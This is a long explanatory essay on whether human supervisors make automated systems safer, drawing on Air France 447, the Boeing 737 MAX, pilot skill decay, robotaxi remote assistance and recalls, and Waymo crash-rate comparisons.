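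China's mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 systems covers both driving and how the car and driver interact, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). Rinnovabili's *Auto a guida autonoma, la Cina avanza sul livello 3* reports that if the driver doesn't respond within 10 seconds, the car must change lanes safely, pull over and stop where it won't obstruct traffic. If that is right, the Chinese standard is stricter than Regulation 157, which lets some cars stop in their lane.

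### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone on a rest break a few minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, published its final report in 2012, after searchers recovered the flight recorders from the seabed.

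Just after 2:10 a.m., ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes used to measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight control computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The engines, wings and controls still worked. The crew could have kept the aircraft flying by leaving the nose angle and thrust roughly unchanged. The procedure for unreliable airspeed also told pilots to set a known nose angle and thrust.

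One copilot took the controls immediately and pulled the nose up. Within about ten seconds, the crew said they had lost the speed readings. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, slowing as it rose, and then stalled. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the pilot mostly kept pulling it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it.

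The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the probes were working again, but the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up.

The equipment made the stall harder to recognize. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings of the wing's angle to the air as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, which could make lowering the nose seem like a mistake. The two pilots' control sticks also moved independently, so the other copilot could not feel that his colleague was pulling back.

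The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died. The crew had noticed the problem and acted within seconds, but they never identified the stall. Neither copilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude, or using the unreliable-airspeed procedure at that height. But the BEA examined more than a dozen similar losses of airspeed on other A330s and A340s, and the crews kept control in all of them.

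### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

The automation on Air France 447 disconnected, and the crew had to fly the plane themselves. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a faulty automatic function kept operating, and pilots had to recognize the fault and stop it.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward. They tend to push the nose up further when the wing is already at a steep angle to the air. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Tilting the stabiliser is a form of trim, an adjustment pilots normally use so they don't have to keep holding the control column forward or back.

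Each MCAS command used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor read much too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser for up to about nine seconds. Pilots could stop and reverse the movement with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switch.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognize and correct the unwanted movement within a few seconds, and would switch off the electric trim if it continued. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. In 2019 the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS movement in a simulator, a result Boeing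 recorded as catastrophic.

The fault occurred on a Lion Air flight on 28 October 2018. The crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The next morning a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. The control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times without identifying the cause, then handed the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The aircraft dived into the sea about 11 minutes after takeoff, killing 189 people.

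Boeing and the FAA then reminded pilots to use the trim cutout switches. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew used them about 35 seconds after MCAS first acted. By then the stabiliser was already pushing the nose down, and the engines were still at takeoff thrust. The aircraft was soon flying so fast that the pilots could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They turned the electric trim back on, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

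Crew errors contributed to both accidents, and reducing thrust would have given the Ethiopian crew a better chance. But Boeing had in effect relied on pilots to respond quickly and correctly instead of using a second sensor. The fault also didn't look like the classic trim runaway that pilots had trained for, which keeps going, because MCAS paused whenever a pilot corrected it.

Before the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and act only once for each high reading. Pilots can now always overcome it by pulling on the column, and they must practise an MCAS failure in a simulator. These changes prepare pilots better for a failure and leave them much less to do if one happens.

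### Which skills fade

Both Air France copilots had thousands of hours of flying experience, but airline pilots spend most of their flying hours supervising an autopilot. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested how this affects manual flying skills by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation.

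The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that the automation normally handles. Many struggled to keep track of their position without a map display, decide which navigation step came next, or recognize that an instrument had failed. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots may keep these skills better if they stay actively involved while supervising the automation.

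The study was small and did not test the same pilots years earlier, so it can't show how much each skill had declined. A larger experiment also found that hand-flying skill fades. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots, though the two groups also flew different aircraft, which may explain some of the gap. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

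These results are compatible, since a pilot can fly less precisely than before and still fly well enough. In emergencies, the loss of diagnostic skill seems more worrying than the loss of precision. The pilot on Air France 447 was making the wrong correction, so more precise handling would not have helped him, although practice at high altitude might have kept his initial correction from being so large.

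Regulators have responded to both problems. In January 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often on ordinary flights. Later that year, largely because of a 2009 stall accident near Buffalo, it issued a rule that gave US airlines until March 2019 to add simulator exercises. Pilots now have to practise recovering from full stalls, flying with unreliable airspeed, and making departures and arrivals by hand. European regulators have introduced similar training in recovering from stalls and other upsets.

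Practice helps less if pilots always know what is coming. For *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) put 18 airline pilots through a stall, a wind shear and an engine failure in a simulator. The pilots did well when the events came in the form familiar from training, but their responses were slower and more varied when the same events came unexpectedly. Airlines can vary the exercises to address this, but car drivers don't get any exercises.

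### Emergencies of seconds and of minutes

The argument for oversight holds only if a person can notice a difficult situation, act in time, and handle it better than the automation would. In emergencies that last seconds, a person who hasn't been watching usually can't notice and act in time. At 130 km/h, a driver who takes an average 2.7 seconds to take over and then brakes fully needs about 180 metres to stop, or five seconds' notice. One who takes 8 seconds needs about 370 metres. If the obstacle appears three seconds ahead, neither can stop in time, so Regulation 157 is right to require the car to respond by itself.

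A person who is already watching can do much better, because they may see the danger developing long before it becomes urgent. Level 2 drivers make thousands of successful corrections this way. Pilots on a takeoff run may have only a second or two to decide whether to stop, but they have discussed that decision beforehand and are watching for reasons to stop. These examples are not evidence that someone reading email could do the same.

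In emergencies that last minutes, people can be far more useful than the automation. In January 2009, geese disabled both engines of a US Airways Airbus over New York. Its pilots had about three and a half minutes to judge that they couldn't reach a runway and to land on the Hudson River instead. All 155 people on board survived. No autopilot then in airline service could have made that decision. Accident reports leave out most successful takeovers, so they make takeovers seem to fail more often than they do.

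But the extra minutes help only if the crew understands the problem. Air France 447's crew had over four minutes to lower the nose and Lion Air's had eleven to turn two switches, which was ample time in both cases. Crews are more likely to succeed if the instruments point to the cause, if they have practised something similar, and if somebody is free to think while somebody else flies. The Lion Air crew that landed safely had a third pilot who was free to think. A level 3 driver has no such help, and is most dependable when the car signals the need to take over well before a motorway exit, keeps driving in the meantime, and can stop safely if the driver doesn't respond.

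## Driverless cars and the people who help them remotely

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so it must provide its own fallback. Companies that run driverless cars and trucks still employ people to assist the vehicles remotely. If a robotaxi's software cannot determine whether a road is closed, it can send camera images to an office in another state or country, where someone looks at them and replies.

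These agents avoid the worst part of a supervisor's job, watching a reliable machine for hours in case it fails, because the vehicle contacts them when it needs something. But this works only under four conditions, and driverless cars have had trouble with each of them: the software must detect that it has a problem, an agent must be free, the agent's answer must be right, and the vehicle must be able to wait or stop safely in the meantime.

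### Advice and remote driving

In remote assistance, a distant person gives a vehicle information or advice while it continues to drive itself. In remote driving, the distant person steers, brakes or accelerates. Aurora, an American company that runs driverless trucks, allows only remote assistance. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the company's agents to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. A truck acts on a suggestion only if its software can find a safe way to do so, and nobody can steer or brake it remotely.

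The delay in the connection makes remote driving harder to do safely. The driver sees the road slightly late, and the commands then take time to travel back. With a delay of 150 milliseconds in each direction, a car doing 30 mph (48 km/h) travels 4 metres before it can respond to something its camera has just captured, even if the driver reacts instantly. At 10 mph it travels 1.3 metres. Someone only answering a question about a closed road can take several seconds if the car is stationary or can continue safely while it waits.

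Tesla, whose robotaxi service started in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, allows some remote driving. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, it describes direct control as a last resort. A remote agent can take control only if the car is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and cannot drive it faster than 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla says that a car stuck in a dangerous place would otherwise have to wait there for its staff or the emergency services. Agents can also move the car a short distance forwards or backwards, change its destination, unlock its doors and reboot its systems.

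The speed limit removes most of the danger that comes from delay, but a person standing against the car or lying beside it is still at risk because an agent might not see them through the cameras.

Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close. If a car stops partly in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move a short distance onto the shoulder at 2 mph and at fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training, according to Waymo's letter to Markey.

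### From the car's question to its next move

Waymo's *Advice, not control* and the company's letter, both dated 17 February 2026, explain what happens when a car asks for help. When the software meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle that may or may not be about to move, it sends a request. A central system assigns the request to an available agent certified for that type of question. Meanwhile, the car's software stays in control and keeps looking for a solution.

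The median one-way connection delay is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for agents abroad. The agent then has to study the scene and enter a reply. Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

An agent may help one car and then another in a different city. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, partly because they send requests even when they could confidently go ahead. If a reply arrives in time, the software compares it with what the sensors now detect, and may follow, delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross that path. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the agent suggested rejoining the road, and the car did so.

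Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether a passenger has left a mess. The most senior agents, all in the United States, form an Event Response Team that handles collisions, talks to passengers and the police, and arranges towing. In 2025 Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance. The auditors spent several days at one of the centres and confirmed that the programme followed the industry's guidance.

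### What the companies disclosed to Senator Markey

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half the agents were in the Philippines. To find out how hard such agents work, Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked Waymo, Tesla, Aurora and four other companies on 3 February how often their vehicles request help and how often the answer changes what a vehicle does. All seven refused to say, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office.

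Several companies called the figures trade secrets. May Mobility added that the numbers could be misleading because each company counts differently. That concern is partly valid, since a car that requests confirmation it doesn't need would look less capable than one that guesses. But a regulator could fix this by defining what counts as a request. Motional did report that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. Its cars have evidently become better at getting round obstacles, but these percentages don't show how many interactions there were in total.

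Markey's office argues that frequent human help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Waymo's own figures limit how much help its cars could be getting. Seventy agents working around the clock put in 11,760 hours a week, while Waymo's cars were driving over 4 million miles and providing over 400,000 rides a week. Even if the agents never paused, that would be at most 1.8 minutes of human attention per ride, or 11 seconds per mile. A car averaging 20 mph takes three minutes to drive a mile, so it could have a person's attention for at most about 6 per cent of the time. A staff that size couldn't be secretly driving the cars. A few seconds of help could still decide whether a ride succeeds, so these figures don't show how much the cars depend on it.

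Most of the companies did report how long a signal takes to travel between vehicle and agent.

| Company | Reported one-way delay | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
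| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | No |

Markey's office considers the longer delays dangerous and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe, but it acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance unsafe. An extra tenth of a second can hardly matter if the agent needs several seconds to think and the car avoids collisions in the meantime. Delay matters far more for Tesla, the only company that permits remote driving, so the most serious gap in the table is that Tesla gave no figure.

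The companies' vehicles pull over or stop if they lose the connection to their remote agents. This suggests that the vehicles may need agents to finish a trip. Markey's office sees it as an admission that they rely on agents to get through dangerous situations, but it is weaker evidence for that, because a truck that can leave the freeway without an agent's answer has its own fallback. The fallback may still leave passengers or cargo stranded.

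### When many cars ask at once

The number of agents a fleet needs depends on how often the cars send requests and how long each one takes:

agents busy = cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600

The request rates aren't public, so any example has to assume them. Suppose that all 3,000 cars are on the road, each sends one request an hour that needs an answer, and an agent spends 30 seconds on each request. On average, 25 of the 70 agents are busy, and a car almost never has to wait. At four requests an hour per car, the cars would need 100 agents.

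The service gets worse suddenly between those two points. Seventy agents can answer 140 requests a minute, and waits stay short at almost any rate below that. At four requests per car per hour, 200 arrive every minute, so the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach an agent.

A fleet's requests for help are unlikely to quadruple on an ordinary day, but a single event can affect hundreds of cars at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to, but they sometimes also sent a request for a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000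 dark junctions that day, but that the surge of requests had created a backlog. Some cars waited at junctions for answers and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service that evening.

By the same arithmetic, 800 cars in the city each sending a request every four minutes would keep 100 agents busy, not counting requests from Phoenix or Los Angeles. The 800 is an assumed number, and Waymo's staffing that evening is not public. But a company that staffs for average demand will run short when most of its cars in one city meet the same problem at once.

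Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its agents are and can bring in more of them or take robotaxis out of service. Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It planned to tell its cars when there was a power cut, so that they would cross dark junctions with less hesitation. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and dropping some of them was probably right for a manoeuvre the cars had performed thousands of times. But nobody would then catch the occasional mistake that a confirmation might have prevented.

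### The school bus in Austin

An agent who answers promptly can still be wrong. Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. The street is undivided, with two through lanes in each direction. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car travelling east stopped first, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

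Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed on the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. The car behind it did the same, and there was no crash.

The Waymo car had stopped correctly, while the five human-driven cars passed the bus. The remote agent's answer then led the Waymo car to make an illegal manoeuvre. People who argue for human oversight have to account for mistakes like this.

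All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice, and his office cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt them. The cars may still reject some dangerous advice. Waymo's software could refuse a path that led into a cyclist because the sensors had detected the cyclist. In Austin, the agent instead answered a question about the bus, which the software had sent because its own assessment was uncertain. The car could check whether the lane ahead was clear, but it had no reliable way to check the agent's answer.

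The protection is therefore weakest for the questions the software is least able to answer, where human help is most useful. A better safeguard would account for how much harm each mistake could do. Waiting unnecessarily for a parked bus delays the car by perhaps a minute, but passing a bus that is loading children might kill one of them. Waymo could require a second agent to agree before a stopped car passes a possible school bus, or keep the car waiting while its cameras detect flashing red lights.

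Markey's office also asks whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or received an outdated image because of a slow connection. The agent's location makes both less likely, since Waymo's agents with foreign licences work at its centres in the Philippines, where delays are also longest. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its account. It is also not known how often agents make such mistakes, so one wrong answer doesn't show that they do more harm than good.

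Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed a month before the Austin case, said that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus but set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had received new software. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it was examining had happened after it.

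### Closed freeway lanes

The car in Austin did send a request for help. Waymo's failures on freeways were more worrying, because software that doesn't recognize a closed lane won't request help with it.

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how its cars drove into roadworks the following spring. In six separate events on 11 and 19 April, cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. The software had failed to recognize the roadworks, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

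Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software was supposed to recognize roadworks more reliably, rank them above other hazards, and slow the car if it might be driving through them. Waymo also gave its remote agents more ways to help a car that had already entered a work zone. Driverless freeway trips resumed from 25 June.

The failures also resumed. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy*.

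The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass a highway patrol unit that was holding back traffic, a manoeuvre known as a traffic break. As Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody overtakes, which clears the road ahead for people to remove debris or deal with an accident. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first met one in California, but he guessed that he should stay behind the police, which the Waymo software failed to do.

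California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. After the department announced the restriction on 17 November, Waymo also stopped freeway trips in its other American markets, Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports. Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

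On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. Both cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no software remedy for the problem when it filed the recall, and its cars were still staying off freeways at the start of December.

The other recall follows a crash on 8 May and concerns police directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies reports that an officer at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. A human driver would have remembered that the officer was still there. Waymo had finished updating the software for this problem by 6 November.

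Before the autumn incidents, Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in the safety of automated vehicles, had questioned in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* whether the company tested its quick software fixes properly and why it had not issued recalls from the start. The events of October and November strengthen his criticism, since they came after both a quick fix and a recall. But they don't show that the June update achieved nothing. By the autumn, Waymo had a larger fleet and had added freeway service in Austin, so the rate of incidents per mile might have fallen even though incidents continued. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it did without knowing the number of freeway miles.

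None of the closed-lane incidents reported in the autumn caused a collision or an injury. But every car runs the same software, so several are likely to make the same mistake around the same time. Human drivers also enter closed lanes when they are drunk, confused or impatient, but seven sober drivers would be unlikely to make the same mistake on the same day. A road crew might have just enough warning to get out of the way of one Waymo car driving between the cones, but several more might be following it.

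### When pulling over causes harm

A driverless car in trouble can stop, but a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed that it matters where and how it stops.

A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but also hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision. The software was designed to pull over after that type of collision, so the car set off again with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) before stopping again. She survived with severe injuries.

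California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars so that they would stay still after such a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

The car would have done less harm if it had stayed where it was. Engineers whom Cruise hired to analyse the crash concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. A remote agent had no real chance to do the same, because the car covered those 20 feet in a few seconds, about as long as an agent might need just to make sense of the images.

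Pulling over is often the right choice after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a fast lane may cause another crash. Waymo has kept it as the default. The company explains in its letter that an alert about a possible collision should reach its staff in about a tenth of a second, but that the car will pull over whether or not they confirm the collision. The car therefore doesn't depend on a connection that the crash might have damaged, but it has to determine on its own that nobody is underneath it or pinned against it.

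Unlike an elevator, a car has no single state that is nearly always safe. The safest choice may be to stay where it is, move to the shoulder, or drive on to the next exit, and the software has to understand the situation to choose correctly. If it has just misunderstood the situation, it may also choose the wrong place to stop for the same reason.

### The routine work that remains

Remote agents are a small part of the staff behind a driverless fleet. In its letter, Waymo also lists professional drivers who test the technology, mechanics, electricians who maintain the chargers, security guards, and workers who get the cars ready for passengers. People also have to recover cars that cannot move. If an agent cannot resolve a problem remotely, Motional sends field staff, and the car waits in a minimal risk condition until they arrive.

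Remote agents' shifts and breaks differ between companies. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, day or night, with breaks, and can report that they are too tired to continue. May Mobility's agents work under eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes. Experiments on vigilance support the shorter stretches, although an agent with a steady supply of questions isn't watching for rare signals.

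Motional's training for remote agents takes about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course. Waymo tests agents separately for each type of request and retrains them every six months. An agent who makes a mistake loses their certificate at once and has to complete more training before returning. Remote agents therefore get regular practice and feedback from somebody who knows the right answer, which drivers of level 2 cars never get.

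### Whether the cars meet situations they cannot handle

Driverless cars in 2026 plainly meet situations they cannot handle, as the first premise of the argument for oversight holds. Waymo's recalls over school buses, closed lanes, hand signals and flooding are examples. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that on faster roads, a car might detect a flooded lane that it could not safely cross, then slow down without stopping. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall of 3,791 vehicles, it noted that Waymo had restricted its cars' operation in bad weather and updated their maps as an interim measure. In effect, Waymo had excluded floods from the operating domain until it could improve the software. Even so, it had to pause service in parts of Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reports.

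Such failures are rare for any one passenger. Waymo was providing about half a million rides a week in the autumn, or roughly 2.9 million between 1 October and 9 November, when the 11 closed-lane incidents occurred. That is about one incident per 260,000 rides, which would take a person riding twice a day about 350 years. The rate on freeways was higher, because many of the rides did not use one. The low overall rate is consistent with Waymo's claim that its cars crash much less often than human drivers. Across the whole fleet, though, there were about two incidents a week, some of them among people working on the road.

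Remote assistance helps in only some of these situations, such as an odd obstacle or an ambiguous sign, where the software flags low confidence and the car can wait. It did little about the closed lanes because the cars were already driving through them at speed. A company could assign someone to watch every car on the freeway, but that person would have the same trouble as any supervisor of a reliable machine, and would also have a delayed connection and be unable to feel the car move.

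People eventually intervened in the freeway failures for the whole fleet at once. Waymo's safety committee reviewed the Bay Area incidents the next day and restricted freeway driving, and California's regulator did the same in November when the repairs had not been enough. They had days to look at the evidence and did not need to understand any single scene as it unfolded. But because they acted only after somebody saw the pattern, cars kept entering closed lanes in the meantime, including on 9 November, four days after three of them had driven into the roadworks near Burlingame.

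## Whether a human supervisor makes the system safer

People who supervise a machine can prevent accidents, but they can also cause ones that the machine would have avoided. A Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving in a fatal crash, and a remote agent's wrong answer led a Waymo car to pass a school bus that was picking up children. The fourth premise of the argument for oversight is that a human supervisor does not make the system less safe overall. This premise is hard to test because most of the accidents that people prevent leave no record.

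### The break-even condition

Suppose that a machine left to itself has f failures per 100,000 hours, each of which would cause an accident. A supervisor catches a share c of them in time. Over the same hours the supervisor also causes a accidents, for example by interrupting the machine while it is working correctly. The accident rates are:

without a supervisor: f

with a supervisor: f × (1 − c) + a

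The supervisor therefore makes the system safer only if:

f × c > a

The table uses invented numbers. The share caught falls as failures become rarer, as the experiments on vigilance would lead one to expect.

| Failures per 100,000 hours (accidents without a supervisor) | Share caught | Failures missed | Accidents the supervisor causes | Accidents with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
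| 1 | 70% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

The supervisor prevents most accidents with the least safe machine, helps slightly with the middle one, and makes the safest one more than five times as dangerous. Better vigilance would not solve the problem with the safest machine, which would have 0.1 accidents on its own, because even a supervisor who caught every failure would still cause 0.5. A supervisor who caught half the failures would make that machine safer only if they caused fewer than 0.05 accidents.

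Designers can reduce the accidents that supervisors cause by limiting what supervisors can do. Waymo's remote agents advise a car but don't steer it, and Tesla's remote agents can drive a car only at very low speed. Each limit also removes a way to correct the machine, so such limits make the most sense once failures are rare.

### What the model leaves out

An automated system's failure rate depends partly on whether its designers expect somebody to be watching. Boeing let MCAS rely on one sensor because it assumed that pilots would correct a fault within seconds. A fairer test of whether pilots make the system safer would therefore compare the original MCAS, with pilots, to the system Boeing would have had to build if it could not count on them. Comparing it to the same MCAS without pilots makes them look indispensable because the design relied on them.

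The model also requires a known failure rate, which nobody has when a machine is new. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a new car has 0.1 failures per 100,000 hours and a 10 per cent chance that it has 10. Using the figures in the table, the expected number of accidents per 100,000 hours is 1.09 without a supervisor and about 0.65 with one. Supervision is therefore worth having, even though it will probably cause more accidents than it prevents. A fleet of 3,000 cars drives 100,000 hours in a day and a half, so a week or two of driving would easily show which rate is right. The initial uncertainty is therefore a weak reason to keep a specialist behind the wheel permanently, though it is a good reason to start with one.

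A larger omission is that vehicles running the same software share its faults. Suppose an update makes each car in that fleet cause an accident once every 10,000 hours. One car could drive for more than a year without trouble, but the fleet would have an accident about every three hours. If staff noticed the pattern and stopped the cars after ten hours, there would be three accidents, compared with 72 if they took ten days. People who monitor the whole fleet can therefore prevent many accidents even if they never catch an individual failure in time. But one bad instruction from them could also reach every car.

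### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars provide the best data, because they have driven hundreds of millions of miles with nobody on board to correct them. Waymo publishes a regularly updated comparison of its cars with human drivers. The latest edition, announced on 24 September 2026, covers 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It counts every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

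| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The uncertainty in these figures depends mostly on how many crashes Waymo's cars had. The serious-injury figure is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. If the human rate is exact, the true reduction could be between roughly 85 and 99 per cent. For injuries of any kind, Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes against an expected 1,024, which gives a much narrower range of about 79 to 85 per cent.

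Waymo built the human benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It kept only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, excluding freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where they drive most. It also raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be smaller, but still about 74 per cent.

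A company has an interest in a flattering comparison, but independent researchers have also found a large reduction in crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from IIHS, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, a ratio of 0.32 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes that caused nonfatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

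The main difficulty was deciding which crashes to count. Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report almost any contact, while human drivers often don't report even crashes that cause substantial damage. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes.

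The result depends heavily on that judgement. Counting all 372 crashes would give Waymo a rate of 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate, although the human rate would then have to include unreported scrapes too. The two rates would be equal if the researchers had wrongly dismissed about 139 of the 308 crashes they left out, or 45 per cent. Across all companies, federal records mentioned the police in only 16 per cent of the crashes the researchers judged unreportable, so an error big enough to erase the difference is unlikely.

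The size of the benefit is less certain than its existence. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS use 1.27. Unreported crashes account for some of this gap. Most of the rest is probably geographic, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area and Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars work. Waymo's approach is more appropriate in principle, but the choice of weighting can change the benchmark severalfold. Waymo's own injury crash rate in the city is 0.67, about half the lower benchmark.

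### Empty cars and other criticisms

About half of the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside who could be injured. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that someone was injured in 28 per cent of driverless crashes across several companies, compared with 66 per cent of human drivers' crashes. When the driverless car had people inside, the share was 44 per cent. Empty cars therefore explained about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in severity.

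Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole result. Another objection is that empty miles shouldn't count because they take nobody anywhere. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, counting only miles with a passenger would double its injury crash rate to about 1.3, still well below the human rate of 3.77.

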